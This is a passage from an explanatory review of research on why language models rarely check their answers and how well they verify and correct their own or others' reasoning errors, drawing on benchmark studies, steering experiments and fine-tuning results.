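Kang and colleagues report that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones, and Long and colleagues found the highest share of reflective steps on MATH500 in all four of their models. But *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found that the number of reflection tokens rises with a problem's complexity. Both can be true, because they measure different things. The averages that Kang and colleagues published for Qwen3-8B show how:

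| Per trace | MATH500 (easier) | AIME 2025 (harder) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidate answers | 6.94 | 3.72 |
| Tokens up to the first candidate | 2,522 | 12,254 |
| Tokens after the first candidate | 2,345 | 3,705 |
| Share of tokens after the first candidate | 48% | 23% |

On the easier problems, the models repeat their answers more often and spend a larger share of the trace doing so, though only six of the eight give more candidate answers on MATH500. On the harder problems, all eight write more text in total after the first answer.

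Part of the mismatch therefore comes from the long search for a first answer on hard problems, which leaves everything after it as a smaller share of the trace. Checks on easy problems may also take fewer tokens. Based on the table's figures, Qwen3-8B wrote about 400 tokens between candidates on MATH500 and about 1,360 on AIME 2025. Checks on easy problems may be more likely to succeed, too. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that models acting as checkers recognise right answers more reliably on easier problems. On hard ones, they often work out their own answer, get it wrong and reject the right answer because it doesn't match theirs.

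None of this explains why a model keeps going after it has confirmed an easy answer. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that a model forms a quick guess when it reads the question and reflects more if its reasoning leads to a different answer. To estimate the guess, they made models answer each question 64 times without reasoning. They then split each benchmark's questions in half by how far the guesses were from the reasoned answer. In the main results, traces were 21–43% longer for the half where the guesses were further away.

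They also tested the cause by fine-tuning a model on statements about the answers to letter-counting questions. Compared with control training, training on false statements lengthened its traces from 355.5 to 454.9 tokens, and training on true ones shortened them from 600.8 to 412.1. This is good evidence that a conflicting guess can prolong a trace. But it doesn't explain the difference between MATH500 and AIME. The models' immediate answers were almost never right on AIME 2024, so the theory predicts more reflection on that harder set.

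In another experiment, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the model's input as soon as it reached its first answer. The model wrote 31–53% less after that point. Accuracy fell by about half a point on the letter-counting tasks and rose on the logic and AIME problems, partly because the model got stuck in repetition less often. The model could still substitute its answer into any conditions it had copied into its trace, but it could no longer reread the question, which is how the model in the apple problem noticed the sister's apples. Because accuracy fell little or not at all, rereading the question can't have corrected many wrong answers on these tasks.

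## Why does a chat model stop at its first answer?

A reasoning model with thinking on often states its answer several times before it finishes, while an ordinary chat reply tends to end soon after the first answer. This may be because the examples that developers train a model on contain few checks, or because the training rewards only the final answer. Developers may also push models towards short, fast replies. And a model may build on a mistake it has already written instead of checking it.

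The evidence for these explanations varies a lot. It is causal if researchers changed the suspected cause and the model's behaviour changed with it, and correlational if they only observed that the two occur together. An explanation supported only by argument is a conjecture.

### Stopping straight after the answer

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied the point at which a model stops. They asked three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. The answer must meet two conditions, so a model can check it by substitution. They kept only wrong answers that the model could recognise as wrong when asked about them separately. A model might name Hillary Clinton but say in another conversation that she was born in Chicago.

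They then put the wrong answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. It took back between 1.5% and 26% of these answers, depending on the model and the question set.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B stopped straight after the name 74% of the time. To find out why, Yang and Jia looked at its activations, the numbers the network computes at each token. They used unrelated trivia questions to measure the average difference between activations after right answers and after wrong ones. When they shifted Llama's activations towards the "right answer" side at the last token of the name, it stopped there 99% of the time. When they shifted them the other way, it stopped there only 0.2% of the time. Instead, it tended to add details such as a birthplace, and it took back most of its answers.

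This is causal evidence that an internal signal of correctness helps determine whether the model stops. But the signal doesn't reliably match whether the answer is correct. In one version of the test, where the activations were shifted towards "wrong", only about half of the answers Llama took back were wrong.

A longer reply doesn't guarantee a check either. On the same kind of question, Qwen2.5-7B stopped right after the name only 0.3% of the time, but it retracted just 11% of its wrong answers.

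### The same error in two places

A chatbot's software joins the conversation into one long text, with markers showing which parts the user wrote and which the model wrote. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) used these markers to distinguish errors a model can't correct from errors it can correct but doesn't.

In one version of the test, the user asks for 1 + 1, and the model continues a reply that already begins with "The answer is 3." In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model starts a new reply. A model that corrects the error only in the second version has the ability to correct it.

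Tsui measured the difference with this formula:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

On very easy questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right final answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own turn. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was 1 − 42.7/99.7, or 57%. A blind spot of zero would mean that the position of the error made no difference.

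The test had three parts. The first had 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. For the second, GPT-4.1 inserted reasoning errors into solutions to 1,313 GSM8K problems. The third had 448 harder mathematics problems, with real errors that language models had made in their solutions. Across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%.

| Average accuracy | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Model's turn, plus "Wait" |
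|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Grade-school problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

For the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, inside the model's own turn, and let the model continue. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which doesn't mean that the models corrected 89.3% of the errors. On the harder mathematics, they still reached the right answer only about half the time. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

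Since only one word changed, this is good causal evidence that the models could have corrected many of these errors but didn't. But every case contained an error, so the experiment can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

Thinking mode had about the same effect as "Wait". With thinking off, Qwen3-14B averaged 11.7% accuracy on errors in its own turn. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, and turning thinking on instead raised it to 84.3%. The same trained network can therefore correct an error in one mode that it leaves alone in the other.

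### What the example data leave out

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. Five widely used datasets for ordinary chat models contain hardly any of the words that tend to introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm". The median example in each has none, and at least 95% of examples have no more than one. In two large collections of traces from reasoning models, the median trace has 30 of these words in one collection and 170 in the other.

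These counts are rough correlational evidence. Reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary replies, so any word is likely to appear more often in them. The list also includes "But" and "No", which often have nothing to do with correcting a mistake.

Tsui then tested the explanation by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 traces from one of the reasoning collections. The blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces were about subjects other than mathematics, so the model probably hadn't just become better at mathematics.

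The formula makes this improvement look somewhat larger than it was, because the model also got worse at correcting errors in the user's turn. On the grade-school problems, accuracy on errors in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while accuracy on the user's errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. The published blind spot after training is 35%, down from 97%. If accuracy on the user's errors had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would still have fallen to 44%.

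The experiment is causal evidence that examples of correction can teach a model to correct errors within its own response. It is weaker evidence that a lack of such examples caused the problem, since training on them could help even if the cause was something else.

The type of example also seems to matter. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that supervised training on artificial errors did not teach models to correct their own, even when the artificial errors covered the plausible mistakes. Tsui took examples from reasoning models and tested the fine-tuned model on errors placed in its turn, not on its own mistakes, so the two results are compatible. Together, they suggest that adding a few corrections to the training data may not be enough.

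### Does it matter whose error it is?

Tsui also looked for the blind spot in the model's activations. At the end of an error, these differ depending on whether the error is in the user's turn or the model's, and Tsui calls the average difference the conversational-role direction. Shifting Llama's activations in this direction, towards the pattern for a user's error, raised accuracy on the grade-school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random shift of the same size had no effect.

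This is also causal evidence, but the effect explains only part of the gap, since Llama reached 65.2% when the error was actually in the user's turn. "Wait" barely moves the activations along this direction, so it must work mostly in some other way. Tsui suggests that models learn from ordinary text that such words often come before a second look.

When the error is in the user's turn, the model also starts a new reply, and Tsui's design can't separate the effect of the new reply from the effect of the label. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) came closer in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They put a wrong statement in a model's own reasoning and told the model to audit its work. In other versions, they also repeated the statement word for word as a user message, a tool's output or a stored memory.

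In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, models explicitly rejected the statement more often when it was labelled as coming from outside than when it was labelled as their own thought. The increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points, but the exact figures are uncertain because each combination had only 30 tasks. In a control experiment, repeating the statement while still labelling it as the model's own thought raised the rejection rate by only 6.7 points, so the outside label does more than draw attention to the statement.

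In this experiment, the label mostly affected whether the model openly rejected the error. The share of right final answers hardly changed, and the models often recalculated the result correctly without mentioning the wrong statement. But Tsui's models were not told to audit their work, and the position of the error made a large difference to their final answers.

### Mistakes that models make themselves

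The 64.5% figure is based on errors inserted into the model's turn. For mistakes that a model made itself and left uncorrected, accuracy in its own turn is zero by definition, so the formula gives a blind spot of 100% if the model can correct any of them when they are presented as the user's. Tsui therefore took real mistakes by three small models and showed them to the same models as if the user had made them.

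Even with the mistake moved to the user's message, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of these cases. This is the main limit of the blind spot as an explanation, because it means an unused ability accounts for only part of the failure.

Some of these problems were very hard. In one of the two sources, leaving out the two hardest groups raised the range from 6–10% to 10.5–12.5%, which is still low.

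Tsui treats 4.3–10.8% as a minimum for how often models had the knowledge to catch their own mistakes. The figure may miss some errors that models detected, because a model that rejects the wrong answer but can't find the right one counts as a failure. But some successes may come from solving the problem again and getting a different result by luck.

The low figure makes sense if a model tends to repeat whatever led to its mistake, for example by misreading the problem the same way.

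### Building on what is already written

To test whether models build on their mistakes, researchers can insert an error partway through a solution. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models each write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then inserted an error, and the original model continued as if it had written the altered text itself.

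Some ordinary models corrected the error without prompting. In one problem, a worker earned 1.2 times her usual rate for overtime, and the inserted error changed this to 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B first calculated with 1.5, then wrote that the figure in the problem was 1.2 and recalculated. It had compared its working with the original problem, as in a substitution check.

This result is evidence against any claim that ordinary models can't correct themselves, but the inserted errors still greatly reduced accuracy. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 43.1%. The average drop across the six models other than DeepSeek-R1 was 61.6 points, while R1 fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%. Despite the study's optimistic title, its numbers fit well with those of Tsui, who measured a 69% blind spot for Llama 3.3 70B on similar problems.

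The reasoning model QwQ recovered in 66.4% of cases when it continued its own altered text, but in only 24.0% when another model had written the opening. Silver and colleagues suggest that whether it checks depends on the style of the text it is continuing. That would fit the training-data explanation, because QwQ would have learned to check within a particular kind of trace.

*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) found smaller effects in 13 newer models. An arithmetic error in a partial solution lowered accuracy by 18 points on average. Small models lost the most accuracy, with Gemma 3 4B falling from 95% to 39%. GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost none.

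Larger models may therefore be much better at recovering from errors. But some replies in this study refer to "the partial solution", and Gemini 3 Flash described the error as a typo in it. The models may have treated the text as someone else's work, which would make the test closer to Tsui's version with the error in the user's turn. The study doesn't show that these models would catch the same error in their own replies.

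Task difficulty also matters. Jia and Mu (2026, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*) changed a number or an operation in Gemma 2 9B's solutions and had the model continue. On GSM8K, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases. The model reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 94.5%, and openly corrected it in 1.6%. When they made the same sort of numerical change in harder arithmetic problems, 64.5% of the answers were wrong.

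The GSM8K result differs sharply from that of Silver and colleagues, who found that the larger Gemma 2 27B reached the right answer in only 12.1% of cases after an error in its own text. The type of error may explain the difference. If a 2 becomes a 7 in one line, the model may still be able to continue from the correct numbers around it. Silver and colleagues also used errors that changed the meaning of a phrase, such as turning "60% of" into "60% more than", which can make the whole solution wrong.

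Together, these studies give causal evidence that an error in the text can carry through to the answer, but they don't show that generating text one token at a time makes this unavoidable. A model reads both the user's message and its own earlier words, so if it simply built on everything it read, an error in either place should do similar damage. Tsui found a large difference between the two, and so did Chen and colleagues. In Chen and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false statement 83% of the time when it was in the model's own reasoning and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside.

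*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) offers a mathematical theory of how errors spread. It represents each generation step as a matrix describing how a small change at that step affects later ones, and multiplies these matrices to track an error through the text. Such a theory would have to explain why the same words have different effects in the two positions.

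### Rewards for the final answer

If training rewards only the final answer, a check that confirms a right answer adds no reward, but one that leads the model to correct a wrong answer does. This kind of training might therefore encourage corrective checks, as long as the model sometimes makes them.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning on Countdown puzzles. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

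Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failed attempts much more often than Llama. During training, Qwen did both more often, while Llama still rarely did either. Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that already appears in successful attempts. The comparison alone is correlational, because the two models differ in many other ways.

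To test the cause, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that showed particular behaviours, and fine-tuned Llama on them before the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or beat Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well, provided they showed the same behaviours. Training on meaningless filler of the same length left Llama at about 30–35%, so the benefit didn't come from longer responses alone.

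This is strong causal evidence that early examples affect what a model later learns from rewards. It is weaker evidence about checking in particular. All five sets of examples with useful behaviours included backtracking, which means abandoning an approach that isn't working, so none showed checking without it.

Rewarding a model for its final answer doesn't explain missing checks very well by itself. Qwen learned to check more under such rewards, and the share of verification steps also rose in Pardinas and colleagues' model. The explanation works better for a model like Llama, which rarely checked before training, so there was little checking to reinforce.

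At first, Qwen checked its attempts with written remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training, it tried one combination after another until it reached the target, without commenting on the failures. A reward for the final answer gives a model no reason to make its checks visible to a reader.

### Do people write down their checks?

Language models first learn from text written mostly by people. If people usually publish a solution without the check, that text will contain few checks for models to imitate. Gandhi and colleagues looked for checking and backtracking in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text, OpenWebMath and FineMath. They used a language model to label the documents and found that both behaviours were infrequent.

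"Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners" describes an experiment on whether training text affects a model's later behaviour. The researchers selected OpenWebMath documents rich in four reasoning behaviours, including checking, and had a model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers. They trained Llama further on this text before reinforcement learning on the game Countdown, and it improved about as much as Qwen. Llama improved much less after training on similar text that contained little of these behaviours. This shows that training text affects later behaviour, at least for one small model and one game.

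It is less clear why the checks are missing from the text. George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945) recommends checking the result as part of "looking back", the last of its four stages of problem solving. But an author may check a solution on scrap paper and publish only the clean version, or may not check it at all, and the published text looks the same either way.

Textbooks would be a good place to look for an answer. *Representation of Problem-Solving Procedures* (2007) used Pólya's four stages to compare school textbooks from China, Singapore and the United States. But Wang and Qi write in *To what extent do mathematics textbooks offer opportunities for student reflection?* (2026) that little is known about how far textbooks encourage students to reflect on their work.

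Models may inherit a human habit of not checking answers, but this is a conjecture. In *Why Is It Crucial to Check Your Work in Differential Equations?*, a professor who posts on Physics Forums as mathwonk reported that students had checked only one of 112 graded problems, and that only about 40% of the answers were right. The students neglected this step even though one can usually check a solution to a differential equation by substituting it back. This evidence is anecdotal, since it comes from one professor's experience with one group of students.

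### Raters and the cost of a longer reply

Developers also train chat models on people's preferences between replies. Tsui argues that people strongly favour polished answers over ones that contain a mistake and a correction, but doesn't measure this. The claim is plausible, since a rater who sees a retraction may well prefer a reply that was right from the start. This preference is only a conjectured reason for missing checks, and it wouldn't necessarily discourage all checking, because the same rater might like a short check that confirms a right answer.

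Pressure for short, fast replies is also a conjecture here, but a calculation shows how it could work. Suppose training gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts a small penalty for each token. More checking pays off only if

gain in accuracy > penalty per token × extra tokens

In Kang and colleagues' data for Qwen3-8B on MATH500, the text after the first answer added 0.052 points per problem and used 2,345 tokens. With a penalty above about 0.022 points per thousand tokens, the model would score higher by stopping at its first answer.

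A substitution check can be much shorter than that, perhaps 30 tokens for the bat-and-ball problem. The same penalty would deduct about 0.0007 points for those tokens, so the check would be worthwhile if it corrected one answer in 1,500. A length penalty could therefore explain why a model doesn't solve a problem again, but it doesn't explain well why the model would leave out a one-line check that works.

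## When a model is asked to check an answer, can it tell right from wrong?

A model that stops at its first answer might still be able to tell whether that answer is right if asked. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by showing models a problem with an answer and asking whether the answer is right. Models often do better than chance, but they also reject right answers and accept wrong ones. Recent models are particularly likely to accept their own mistakes.

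### The generation-verification gap

Checking an answer can take far fewer steps than finding it, but a language model can make mistakes while checking, so it also matters whether its verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the answers that pass the model's check minus the accuracy of all its answers.

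As an invented example, suppose a model answers the bat-and-ball question 100 times, giving the correct answer, 0.05, in 60 replies and 0.10 in the other 40. It then checks every reply and accepts 54 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 74 accepted replies, 73% are right, compared with 60% of all replies, so the gap is 13 percentage points. If the model had accepted half of each group, 60% of the accepted replies would be right and the gap would be zero, even if each check took little work.

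Song and colleagues write the gap as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Model f writes the answers and model g checks them. In self-verification, f and g are the same model. J is the average true score, which equals accuracy if a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The checker gives each answer a score, û_g, and w turns that score into a weight. In the example, w is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, so f[w(û_g)] stands for the accepted answers.

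A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement. In the example, the relative gap is 13 out of 40, or about a third.

They measured both gaps in base models, which have not yet been trained as chatbots. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and checked each answer once. On mathematics problems, almost no kind of check helped the smallest models, although they got a fair number of answers right. With some kinds of check, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computing used in training.

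Sudoku solutions are easy to check, but Song and colleagues found that only the largest models could check them reliably enough to benefit. They used 288 puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid. Three Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters solved about 2% or fewer, and using their own checks to filter their answers barely changed that. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8%, which filtering raised to 25.8%. Song and colleagues suggest that smaller models gained on mathematics because their training text included mathematical checks, whereas it contained few or no Sudoku checks.

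Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) argue in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* that if a model mostly retrieves something similar to what it has seen, the number of steps in a check should hardly affect how well the model performs it. The Sudoku result for small models fits this view, but the large gain in the biggest models is harder to explain unless they can do at least some of the checking.

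### When a check raises accuracy

The generation-verification gap describes choosing among many answers. A chatbot user more often has one answer and asks the model to check it and change it if necessary. Whether this helps depends on the share of answers that are right at first (p), the correction rate (c) and the damage rate (d).

After the check, p(1 − d) of the answers are right ones that the model left alone or confirmed, and (1 − p)c are wrong ones that it corrected. This gives

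accuracy afterwards = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c

Subtracting p leaves a change of (1 − p)c − pd. Accuracy therefore rises only if (1 − p)c is greater than pd, which rearranges to

p < c / (c + d)

In another invented example, a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. The break-even point is a starting accuracy of 0.30/0.40, or 75%. If the model starts with 60 right answers out of 100, it spoils 6 and corrects 12 of the other 40, raising its total to 66. If it starts with 80, it spoils 8 and corrects 6 of the other 20, lowering its total to 78.

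The more accurate a model already is, the lower its damage rate must be, relative to its correction rate, for checking to improve accuracy. At 95% accuracy, the correction rate has to be more than 19 times the damage rate. Both rates vary with the questions and the model, so a rate from one study can't safely be applied to another. Rates for recent systems appear later, alongside checks that software carries out.

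### The early tests

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known negative result. The researchers asked a model a question, told it to review its answer for problems, and then asked the question again with the review included in the prompt. The model received no outside feedback, such as a known answer or a program's output.

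On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, two rounds of checking and revising lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.9% to 74.7%, GPT-4's from 95.5% to 89.0%, and Llama 2 70B's from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 questions, so its drop was 13 answers. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong options look relevant, and that asking the model to find problems pushes it towards another option.

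Earlier studies had reported gains from similar procedures. Huang and colleagues found that these studies had used the known answers to decide when to stop, so the model never had a chance to change a right answer. When Huang and colleagues used the known answers in the same way, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, which means that the model corrected about 35% of its wrong answers once they had been identified for it.

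The wording of the prompt also mattered. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round with a prompt to report any serious problems, but only to 91.0% with a prompt to verify the answer and explain. The second drop is one answer out of 200. Some of the lost accuracy in these experiments may therefore come from asking a model to find fault, not from an inability to judge.

Asking the question several times can work better than having models check their answers. Huang and colleagues tested a debate in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers. The debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K after nine responses, while taking the most common of nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

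In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding a mistake separately from fixing it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of task, including sorting words and tracking objects that people swap. Human annotators marked the first wrong step for four of the tasks, with almost perfect agreement, and a program marked it for the fifth. Five models then had to name that step or state that there was none. GPT-4 did best, answering correctly 52.9% of the time.

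This is a test of forward checking, so it provides no direct evidence about substitution. When the researchers had models reason about each step separately, the models wrongly reported errors in many more of the flawless solutions. Long forward checks are risky because each step is another chance for a false alarm. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, and these mistakes are independent, it will flag 46% of flawless twelve-step solutions.

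In *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?*, Tyen and colleagues (2024) gave PaLM 2 the location of its first mistake and had it continue from there with a different step. Depending on the task, it corrected 18–44% of its wrong answers and changed 0–11% of its right answers to wrong ones. When the location was random, it corrected fewer wrong answers (5–22%) and usually spoiled more right ones. Tyen and colleagues point out that the location of a mistake doesn't reveal the right answer, so the model still had to work out the correction itself.

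Even this help can lower accuracy if accuracy is already high. On the object-tracking task, PaLM 2 corrected 43.9% of its wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of its right ones. At those rates, accuracy improves only if it starts below about 87%. Tyen and colleagues calculate that it would rise from 50% to 68.6%, but fall from 99% to 92.8%. The 6.7% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 45 right answers, 3 of which were spoiled.

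### GPT-4 and answers that are easy to test

Stechly and colleagues chose tasks in which a program can test any answer. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Graph colouring involves assigning colours to points so that no two connected points share a colour. Blocksworld asks for a series of moves that rearranges a stack of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its words disguised. All of these have many possible answers, so a model that learns its answer is wrong cannot easily find the right one by elimination, as it could on a multiple-choice question.

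GPT-4 proposed an answer, then checked it in a separate query. If it rejected the answer, it tried again, for up to 15 rounds. The table shows its accuracy on 100 puzzles of each kind and the errors it made when checking a larger set of answers.

| Task | Accuracy with one attempt | Accuracy with its own checks | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
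| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 97.1% | 0.5% |

In graph colouring, 72.4% of GPT-4's verdicts were correct. A checker that rejected everything would have scored 76.4%, because 382 of the 500 colourings were wrong. GPT-4 rejected almost all of them, including 113 of the 118 correct ones, and its criticisms often mentioned connections that weren't in the graph. Checking helped in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 accepted moderate numbers of wrong answers and rejected moderate numbers of right ones.

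The Game of 24 is the closest of these to a plain substitution check, since the checker only has to evaluate the expression and see whether it equals 24. Given expressions that did equal 24, GPT-4 calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%. It therefore rejected some answers even after calculating them correctly, which shows that a model can fail a substitution check without making an arithmetic mistake.

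These results describe models from 2023, but some later models also had difficulty finding errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble locating the first error in a student's solution even when they were given a correct solution for comparison. GPT-4's checks often failed because it rejected right answers, whereas the main problem for newer models in the largest recent comparison is that they accept wrong ones.

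### Checking its own answers and those of others

That comparison comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, who tested 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families and included base versions of the first three. They solved problems from nine benchmarks, then judged their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from models in other families.

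Lu and colleagues assume that a model keeps producing answers until the checker accepts one. If T is the share of right answers that the checker accepts and F the share of wrong ones, the improvement is

gain = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F) − p

The fraction is the share of accepted answers that are right. With the invented bat-and-ball numbers, the gain is again 73% − 60%, or 13 points. The gain is positive whenever T is greater than F, so any check that is better than chance helps, though it takes more attempts. Such a check may not be enough when the model revises a single answer, because the model also has to make the correction properly and can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The researchers tested the formula on 144 pairs of solver and checker, with up to ten attempts per problem, and the predicted gains matched the real ones well.

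Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model from another family check them. Larger models rejected fewer right answers but didn't consistently accept fewer wrong ones. Models that solved more problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers and gained no more from self-checking than weaker models did.

The prompt presented every answer as a student's, so the models weren't judging answers labeled as their own. In the experiments by Tsui and by Chen and colleagues, moving an error out of the model's own turn made the model much more likely to correct or reject it. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that changing the label doesn't remove the whole problem, because the checker still reasons in the same ways that produced the wrong answer.

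The more a model's own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking, the more of that model's wrong answers it accepted. This evidence is correlational, but the pattern held both within model families and between them.

The advantage of checking another family's work may come partly from averaging. When a strong model such as Qwen3-32B checks other families, it mostly judges weaker models, which leave more room for improvement. Song and colleagues found the same tendency when they varied one model at a time. The gap grew with a stronger checker and shrank with a stronger solver. A lack of room for improvement can't explain why models accept wrong answers more often when they check their own work, but part of the reason could be that a strong model's remaining errors are harder to spot.

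Training after the base stage made the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models better at solving problems and at judging answers from other model families. But it also made them accept more wrong answers when they checked their own work, and they gained less from doing so.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the later models have already checked their work by the time they answer. They found at least one phrase such as "let me check" or "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Counting phrases is a crude way to measure checking, but the difference is too large to be only a matter of style. If a model has already corrected the errors it can recognise, most of those left are ones it can't, so it will tend to confirm them when asked to check again.

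The type of task also mattered. Checking brought larger gains on GSM8K, competition mathematics, Sudoku and small logic puzzles than on questions about science, social science or everyday knowledge. A Sudoku grid can be checked against the rules, but judging a claim about chemistry takes much the same knowledge as answering the question. Gains were also smaller on matrix multiplication, where the obvious check is to redo the multiplication. When models checked their own answers, however, the gains were small on every task.

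The hardest problems may be missing from these results because Lu and colleagues limited replies to 8,192 tokens and discarded those without a final answer. In Kang and colleagues' data, Qwen3-8B needed more than that on average to reach its first answer on AIME 2025.

### Solving the problem again

When asked to check an answer, a model often solves the problem again and compares the results. While collecting examples of checks for *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) told existing models to verify answers without re-solving the problem, but most still tended to re-solve it. A version of GPT-4 followed the instruction better, using methods such as reasoning backwards from the answer.

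Ma and colleagues compared re-solving with this more direct confirmation on the MATH500 problems, using three small models. The figures below are for the first check in each response.

| Model | Right answers accepted, re-solving | Right answers accepted, direct | Wrong answers missed, re-solving | Wrong answers missed, direct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.3% | 77.3% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
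| Qwen2-7B | 90.2% | 76.2% | 32.6% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 91.2% | 82.8% | 43.3% | 32.0% |

Re-solving was more accurate overall than direct confirmation for all three models (73–80%, against 58–66%), but it was biased towards accepting answers. Direct confirmation caught more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

Whether re-solving or direct confirmation is better depends on what the user needs. Llama's right answers were 2.6 times as likely to pass as its wrong ones with re-solving, and 3.5 times as likely with direct confirmation. The ratio also rose for Qwen2.5-Math (from 2.1 to 2.6), but it fell slightly for Qwen2 (from 2.8 to 2.5). For two of the three models, passing a direct check was therefore better evidence that an answer was right. Someone who wants to avoid throwing away right answers would still prefer re-solving.

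Ma and colleagues suspect that the earlier solution influences re-solving more. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, for example, a model that reached 0.10 by subtracting 1.00 from 1.10 may well do the same subtraction the second time, especially with its first solution in view. Even an independent attempt can repeat the error. In the invented example, the model gives 0.10 in 40% of its replies, so a second attempt of this kind would confirm a wrong 0.10 in 40% of cases.

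A substitution check may avoid the error because it starts from 0.10 and uses different arithmetic, without the tempting subtraction. It still fails if the model misreads the puzzle the same way again.

*Variation in Verification* found that re-solving can also lead a checker to reject a right answer on hard problems. The S²R comparison doesn't test substitution alone, because direct confirmation included several other methods. It supports the narrower point that a check misses fewer errors when it doesn't repeat the original solution method.

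### Recognising a fact

Song and colleagues found almost no gap on 3,610 trivia questions, which test recall. Filtering changed the accuracy of the Qwen-2 models by less than one point. A model that lacks a fact has little to check its answer against.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that models can recognise facts that they fail to produce. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open-weight models on ten wordings of each. The models learned to judge statements about the facts before they could state them on request. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the original ones collapsed faster than their ability to recognise them.

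The results differ partly because the studies measure different things. Song and colleagues had models choose among their own answers, which helps only if one of them is right and the model picks it. Davidson and colleagues gave models two candidates, one true and one false. A model that never produces the right answer itself may still recognise it when a user suggests it.

They found the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it answered correctly about 50% of the time. When asked to check scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. At these rates, if two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, GPT-5.4 accepts only the right score in about 70% of cases and only the wrong one in about 2%. In the rest it accepts both or neither, so the user can at least see that its verdicts don't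 settle the question.

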